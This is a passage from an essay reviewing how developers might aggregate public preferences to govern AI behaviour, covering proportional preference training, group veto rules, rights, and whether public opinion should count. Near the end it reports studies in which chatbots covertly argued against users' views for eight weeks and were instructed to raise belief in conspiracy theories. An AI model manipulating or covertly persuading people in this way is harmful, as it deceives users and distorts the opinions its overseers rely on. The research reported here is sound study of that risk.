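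Their method finds the smallest share of people who prefer an answer to any one of its rivals. The share who rank it first cannot be higher than this, because those people prefer it to every rival. The model then gives each answer in proportion to its limit:

π(yᵢ) = uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ,

where uᵢ is the limit for answer yᵢ. Suppose 50% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, while 30% prefer B, C, A and 20% prefer C, B, A. The limits are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, so the model gives A and B 42% of the time each and C 17% of the time. The true first-choice shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. A and C each get 83% of their share, and B gets more than its share.

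The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. With M possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its due share. With ten answers, that limit is one-fifth.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people would prefer the recommended film to a random one, and the smallest fraction of its due share that any film received. Standard RLHF scored 77.8% on the first measure and 0 on the second, because it never recommended some people's favourites. The proportional method scored 59.9% and 0.49. A setting in the method moves gradually between these extremes, so a developer can choose how much overall satisfaction to give up for proportionality.

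The results for language models are less clear. When they trained a small Qwen model on simulated preferences about answer style, the smallest fraction was 0.50 with their method and 0.38 with DPO. For preferences about level of expertise, it was 0.14 with their method and 0.13 with DPO. A second model sorted the answers into groups, which added noise, so the true differences may be larger or smaller.

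Proportional influence may still do little for a small group. If 1% of people want a certain answer and the model gives it 1% of the time, those people will get a different answer 99% of the time. The group also cannot choose which disputes it wins. A religious minority might accept losing every dispute about tone in return for winning the few that concern its faith, but under a proportional rule its wins are spread at random across all disputes.

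The same problem arises if a developer trains several reward models to represent different viewpoints. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) proposes conditions for such a set, one of which is that if a group ranks certain options above all others, the set must reflect this. But with five reward models, each representing a fifth of the population, a group of 2% is entitled to only a tenth of a reward model.

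### Letting groups withhold consent

A group may care more about preventing one unacceptable answer than about getting its favourite. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for deciding which options a society consents to, and leave the choice among those options for later. Each person ranks the options and marks which ones they find acceptable.

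Their basic rule, the disapproval veto core, lets a group block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer more than a certain share of the options to it. This share is 100% minus the group's share of the population. With 100 options, a united group of 5% can block the four it likes least. With four options, at most 75% can rank above the worst one, so a group of 25% or less can block nothing.

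Whoever writes the list of options therefore strongly influences who can block what. If a developer lists 100 answers, and 20 of them are versions of the same insult to the 5% group, the group can still block only four answers.

The basic rule also allows options that very few people accept, if the objectors don't agree on what is worse. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a version in which a group's blocking power depends on its size relative to the number of people who approve of the option. This version blocks any option that fewer than half of people approve of, and gives minorities somewhat more power. With four options, a group needs more than 20% of the population to block its least favourite if everybody else approves of it, but as little as 12.5% if only half of people approve.

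They tested these rules on five datasets, including 319 prompts from CoVal, whose participants could mark any of the four answers as unacceptable. On 50 of the prompts, a simple majority rule accepted at least one answer that a proportional veto would have blocked. The basic veto rule never did this, but on 52 prompts it accepted an answer that fewer than half of the participants approved of. The recommended version made neither mistake.

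These results mostly confirm what the rules guarantee by design. The CoVal data are also a fairly weak measure of consent, because marking answers as unacceptable was optional and some people who objected may have skipped it. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, but a group that wants to block more options has an obvious reason not to. The recommended version can also reject every option. A chatbot would then need a fallback such as declining to answer, which some people may also find unacceptable.

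### Rights that a majority cannot override

All of the methods above except worst-group training give small groups little power, and all of them need some data on the group. A right can protect a group even if it has little power or is missing from the data. For example, a rule that forbids a chatbot to help an employer discriminate by religion protects a faith with a hundred members as much as one with millions, and it covers people no survey has reached.

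Noothigattu and colleagues would use their voting system only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not determine what to do. They had not yet built ethical or legal principles into the system, and they call this the most important next step. They also ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives or dies. A right to equal treatment could settle this by giving both factors zero weight, whatever the average visitor's choices imply.

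OpenAI's refusal to allow political messages tailored to individuals, even though many participants in its study favoured them, shows how such a limit works in practice. It also shows the main drawback, which is that somebody has to decide which interests to protect. OpenAI made that decision itself, and a minority with no say may find its most important interests left out. Rights also don't settle most ordinary disagreements. A chatbot can be cautious or bold about medicine without violating anybody's rights, so the developer still needs a way to combine people's preferences.

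## Should public opinion decide how an AI system behaves?

Anyone who combines people's preferences to decide how an AI system should behave assumes that those preferences ought to count. Writers on AI ethics disagree about whether they should, and why. Some think public support makes a decision legitimate. Others treat public opinion as evidence about what is right, to be weighed with other evidence. Still others treat it as a fact about people that has no authority of its own.

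### Opinion as a source of legitimacy

People hold many reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that even somebody who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else, so building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite their differences. Different traditions may already support some of these principles for their own reasons. People might choose others by voting, or from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows their own beliefs or place in society.

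A vote treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. Gabriel adds that actual endorsement can make a principle binding in a way that a good argument for it cannot. If the public has no say, the developer's staff decide, and few respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to decide. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) traces this argument to the intuition behind "no taxation without representation".

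However, survey respondents, unlike voters, often don't know that their answers may shape a rule, and they cannot dismiss the people who interpret the results. Surveys of simulated respondents have an even weaker claim to legitimacy. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) suggests, among other designs, a chatbot that drafts many answers to a prompt, predicts how a representative group would rate them and returns the winner of this simulated vote. The winning answers might be good, but nobody would have endorsed them. The public constitution of 2023 has a better claim because its 1,002 American participants proposed and voted on the clauses, although they cannot consent for everybody else.

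### Opinion as evidence

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should treat the preferences they collect as information about what people care about, not as goals to satisfy. In their example, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what users would enjoy, but not of whether the chatbot should generate the stories, because the question leaves out the copyright holders.

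Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards, they argue. A good assistant, for example, would respect a user's values without trying to optimize the user's life. Raters already apply such standards when a developer asks them which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful.

If public opinion is evidence of which rules are right, Bayes' rule determines how much it should count. Suppose a developer thinks a proposed rule is as likely to be right as wrong, and that majorities support 70% of right rules and 30% of wrong ones. Majority support then raises the probability that the rule is right from 50% to 70%. If self-interest leads majorities to support 60% of wrong rules instead, the probability rises only to 54%. If other evidence had already reduced the probability to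 20%, majority support would raise it only to 37%, even at the original rates of 70% and 30%.

Nobody can measure these success rates without an independent way to tell which rules are right. Baum points out that the same problem affects any claim that crowds make better ethical decisions, since the crowd's own views can't be used to judge whether its decisions are better. Still, the public plainly knows some things that developers don't, such as how an insult feels to the people it targets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that those most exposed to a harm tend to be better informed about it, which is a reason to give their judgements extra weight. That makes sense if opinions are treated as evidence, but it conflicts with the democratic view that opinions are votes and should count equally.

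### Opinion as a fact without authority

The sceptical view builds on Hume's guillotine, the principle that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" alone. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give the example of somebody who reasons that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. A developer who derives a rule directly from a survey makes the same mistake. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values would make the developer's argument valid, but Kim et al. reject that premise because most people cheat a little and some societies have practised slavery. Removing bad behaviour from the data doesn't solve the problem, because the developer must use other principles to decide what counts as bad.

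They apply this objection to the Moral Machine model of Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. They accept the model as a summary of what people prefer, but see a dilemma in using it to guide real cars. If a culture values the lives of an ethnic minority less, an accurate model would include that prejudice. The Moral Machine website avoided this problem by leaving out ethnicity, but that was itself an ethical choice, and it made the model a less accurate description of the culture.

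I think this is a strong argument against copying whatever people value. It is much weaker against Gabriel, who starts from the ethical premise that people are free and equal and nobody should simply impose contested values on others. A developer could also adopt a narrower premise that doesn't require copying a society's acceptance of slavery, such as that a fair vote should settle reasonable disagreements that threaten nobody's rights.

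Kim, Donaldson and Hooker propose to establish ethical principles by reasoning, then use observation to find out whether an action meets their conditions. If a principle forbids deception, for instance, a developer may need a survey to learn what people take a chatbot's words to mean. But philosophers disagree about the principles as well, so somebody still has to choose between them. Pooling opinions does not avoid that choice. According to Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, it only moves the moral commitments elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. (This is Kevin Baum. The other Baum here is Seth.)

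The narrower premise seems the most defensible of these positions. It still leaves open who votes, on what, and after how much thought.

### Which population counts?

Seth Baum divides the choices behind any "public opinion" into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Developers cannot leave these choices to the public, because they would first have to decide whom to ask. Women's suffrage in the United States raised the same problem, since men voted on whether women could vote.

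A company can reach its own users most easily. Suppose 20% of citizens use a chatbot, and 70% of users but only 40% of other citizens want it to write political messages tailored to individuals. That is only 46% of all citizens, many of whom would receive the messages. Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consider the preferences of everyone the system affects. By that test, users can decide the tone of their own answers, but users alone should not set the rule on political messages.

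Even a national majority is too narrow when an AI system's effects cross borders. Gabriel gives three reasons to look beyond national principles: some societies widely support oppressive practices, moral differences between groups have long caused conflict, and advanced AI may be as hard to divide by country as the internet. Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate systems for groups that disagree, so that minorities wouldn't have to live under everybody else's choice. But this might divide people unnecessarily, and the systems could come into conflict.

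Some of those affected by an AI system cannot answer a survey. About a quarter of the world's population was under 15 when Baum wrote. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals. Future people are harder to represent. Baum warns that leaving them out could seriously harm them, because people typically value future generations less than the present one. But if future people outnumbered living people ten to one and each person had one vote, whoever voted on behalf of future people would win every dispute. It would be safer to protect future people's basic interests with fixed limits, as with rights, than to invent their opinions.

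Past violence also partly determines who is alive to give an opinion. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, observes that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity without the genocides committed against them, and that they tend to place more value on nature and future generations. A simple count of today's opinions therefore gives those values less weight than they might otherwise have had.

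Even with a fixed population, there may be no single public opinion to follow. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| Ranking | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Which option wins depends on how the rankings are counted. C wins under a points system that gives two points for each first place and one for each second. A wins if the option with the fewest first places is eliminated and the other two go to a run-off. B wins if the options are compared in pairs and the narrowest victory is ignored when the results form a cycle. A developer who promises to do what the public wants would still need to choose a counting method.

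### Raw and considered opinion

People also give different answers depending on how researchers ask. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her behaviour would speed, while one that followed her views on how she ought to drive would save energy. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future, in which annual discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit 50 years away counts about 22 times as much as the same benefit today, and at infinity it counts for nothing. Some of this range comes from differences in the studies' topics, but much of it seems to come from how researchers measured the rates.

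One response is to ask people after they have thought about the question. In a deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer again. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want powerful AI to follow the "will of humanity", which they define as everyone's final deliberate judgements about possible futures. Their proposal deals more with measuring these judgements than with combining them, and they leave open how to do the latter.

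Suppose support for letting chatbots discuss medication doses falls from 60% to 45% during a deliberative poll. The second figure is better evidence of how chatbots should behave, provided that the briefing was fair. Choosing between the figures is harder if public opinion is meant to make the rule legitimate, because the rest of the public hasn't taken part in the discussion and may not accept a ban that most people still oppose. Publishing both figures with the participants' reasons would at least give everyone else a chance to reconsider.

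Some evidence suggests that the public likes the idea of reflection. Shortly before ChatGPT's release, researchers asked 1,000 Americans how to choose the instructions for a very capable AI assistant, government adviser or robot. Letting the company choose them was unpopular. Basing them on users' values was popular for the assistant but less so for the government adviser. Across the three systems, the most popular option was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believed best for society.

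This result is weak support for replacing people's stated opinions with considered ones. The survey described the AI as extremely wise, and few people would object to "the best societal outcome" before learning which outcome the AI would choose. The winning option also relies on the AI's judgement, with no public deliberation. The survey itself measured stated opinions, so it doesn't show that people would accept the result of reflection when it went against them.

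A more ambitious idea is to have an AI predict what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer. Baum doubts that more thought always improves moral views. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned carefully and concluded that people should stop having children, which would end humanity. Groups can also reason badly. Conitzer and colleagues worry that "correcting" people's answers could remove valuable information or give someone an excuse to discard inconvenient views. A deliberative poll is easier to trust than such a prediction, because real people change their own minds and others can inspect what they read.

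### Facts and basic rights

Voting can answer factual questions well under the right conditions. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This idea underlies the "epistemic democracy" research that Conitzer and colleagues cite when they argue that broader feedback should make AI more truthful. But if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. The calculation also fails if people all got their answer from the same source.

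That source could be a chatbot. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When instructed to, the models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A developer should therefore not train a model to repeat popular factual beliefs, especially those that chatbots may have spread. Developers can still use surveys to learn which mistakes are common, so that the model can explain them.

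Basic rights should not depend on a poll. The democratic argument for counting everyone's opinion is that people are free and equal, so a majority that denies some people equal standing undermines its own claim to decide. Rights also guard against errors in the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters don't notice a form of discrimination, a model trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm.

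Yet Gabriel favours human rights partly because many cultures already endorse them, for different reasons. Such broad agreement can be a reason to adopt a right without making that right depend on future surveys. Deciding which rights to adopt is harder. Gabriel notes that people widely accept rights against violence, but these give an AI little guidance on what to do. Rights to goods such as healthcare would give it more guidance but have less support.

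### Can a prior freeze values?

A survey records what people thought when they answered it, which may be years before a developer uses the data. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be making similar mistakes. Gabriel also quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have known only deprivation may come to expect little. A model that matched their stated wishes would help keep them deprived.

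Updating the data more often is the obvious remedy, but it may not be enough if the model influences the opinions it learns from. A simple invented model shows why. Let xₜ be the share of the public that prefers cautious answers in year t, and mₜ the share of a chatbot's answers that are cautious. Then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + d + k(mₜ − xₜ),

where k is the fraction of the gap between public and chatbot that the chatbot's influence closes each year, and d is the change from all other causes. Suppose that 60% of people prefer caution at first and k is 5%. After ten years, the share is:

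| Chatbot's answers | If nothing else changes opinion | If other causes lower the share by 1 point a year |
|---|---|---|
| Match opinion and follow it every year | 60% | 50% |
| Match the original 60–40 split for ever | 60% | 52% |
| Exaggerate the current majority every year | 76% | 68% |

The chatbot that never changes slows the shift in public opinion. With these numbers, the shift would eventually stop at 40%, where the gap is 20 points and the chatbot's yearly pull of 5% of that gap offsets the yearly fall of 1 point. Updating the chatbot every year fixes this if it gives answers in the same proportions as the public.

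The last row uses the earlier calculation for preference training with a weak penalty (β = 0.1), where a 60% majority becomes 98% of answers. Regular surveys make the problem worse here, because the developer would see support for caution rise to 68% and might conclude that the public had become more cautious. Without the chatbot, support would have fallen to 50%. The result depends heavily on the invented value of k. If the chatbot has no influence, k is zero and there is no loop.

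### How strongly do chatbots influence opinion?

Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive when people agree to a conversation meant to persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of comparable effects outside such studies.

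Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

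The first result suggests that k is small for incidental remarks on a familiar political subject, and is some of the best evidence against a fast feedback loop. The second result does not mean that chatbots will move a whole population by 21 points. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracies.

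However, the experiment cannot rule out a slow loop. If the covert effect built up at the same rate without fading, it would reach six or seven points in a year, but it might also fade completely. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A widely used model with one consistent tilt would push everyone the same way, and even one point could reverse a narrow majority. People may also be easier to influence on newer questions, such as how chatbots should behave, because they have had less time to form a view.

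Advice falls somewhere between the two kinds of persuasion, because someone who asks a chatbot what to do wants its opinion but has not agreed to a debate. In Pourdavood's study, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured a position in about nine in ten replies to requests for advice. Neither the 1-point nor the 21-point figure measures how much such replies change people's values.

Preventing all influence would be neither possible nor desirable, since people also learn from chatbots. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. In the 2024 paper, Baum argues that a developer needs a standard like this, and that it cannot come from public opinion, because the influence being judged may already have changed that opinion. To take an extreme example, if an AI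 follows the values of everyone now alive, somebody could change its behaviour by killing the people who disagree, and by that rule the change would not be an error.

Developers could test whether a model changes the public opinion used to align it. They could survey people before releasing the model, then randomly assign volunteers to versions that lean different ways and track their opinions for a year or more. Comparing users with non-users would be cheaper but less reliable, because the two groups differ in other ways. If the experiment showed that the model had changed opinions, the developer could estimate what people would have thought without it. Whether to use that estimate or people's current views would remain an ethical decision, since some people may have changed their minds for good reasons.
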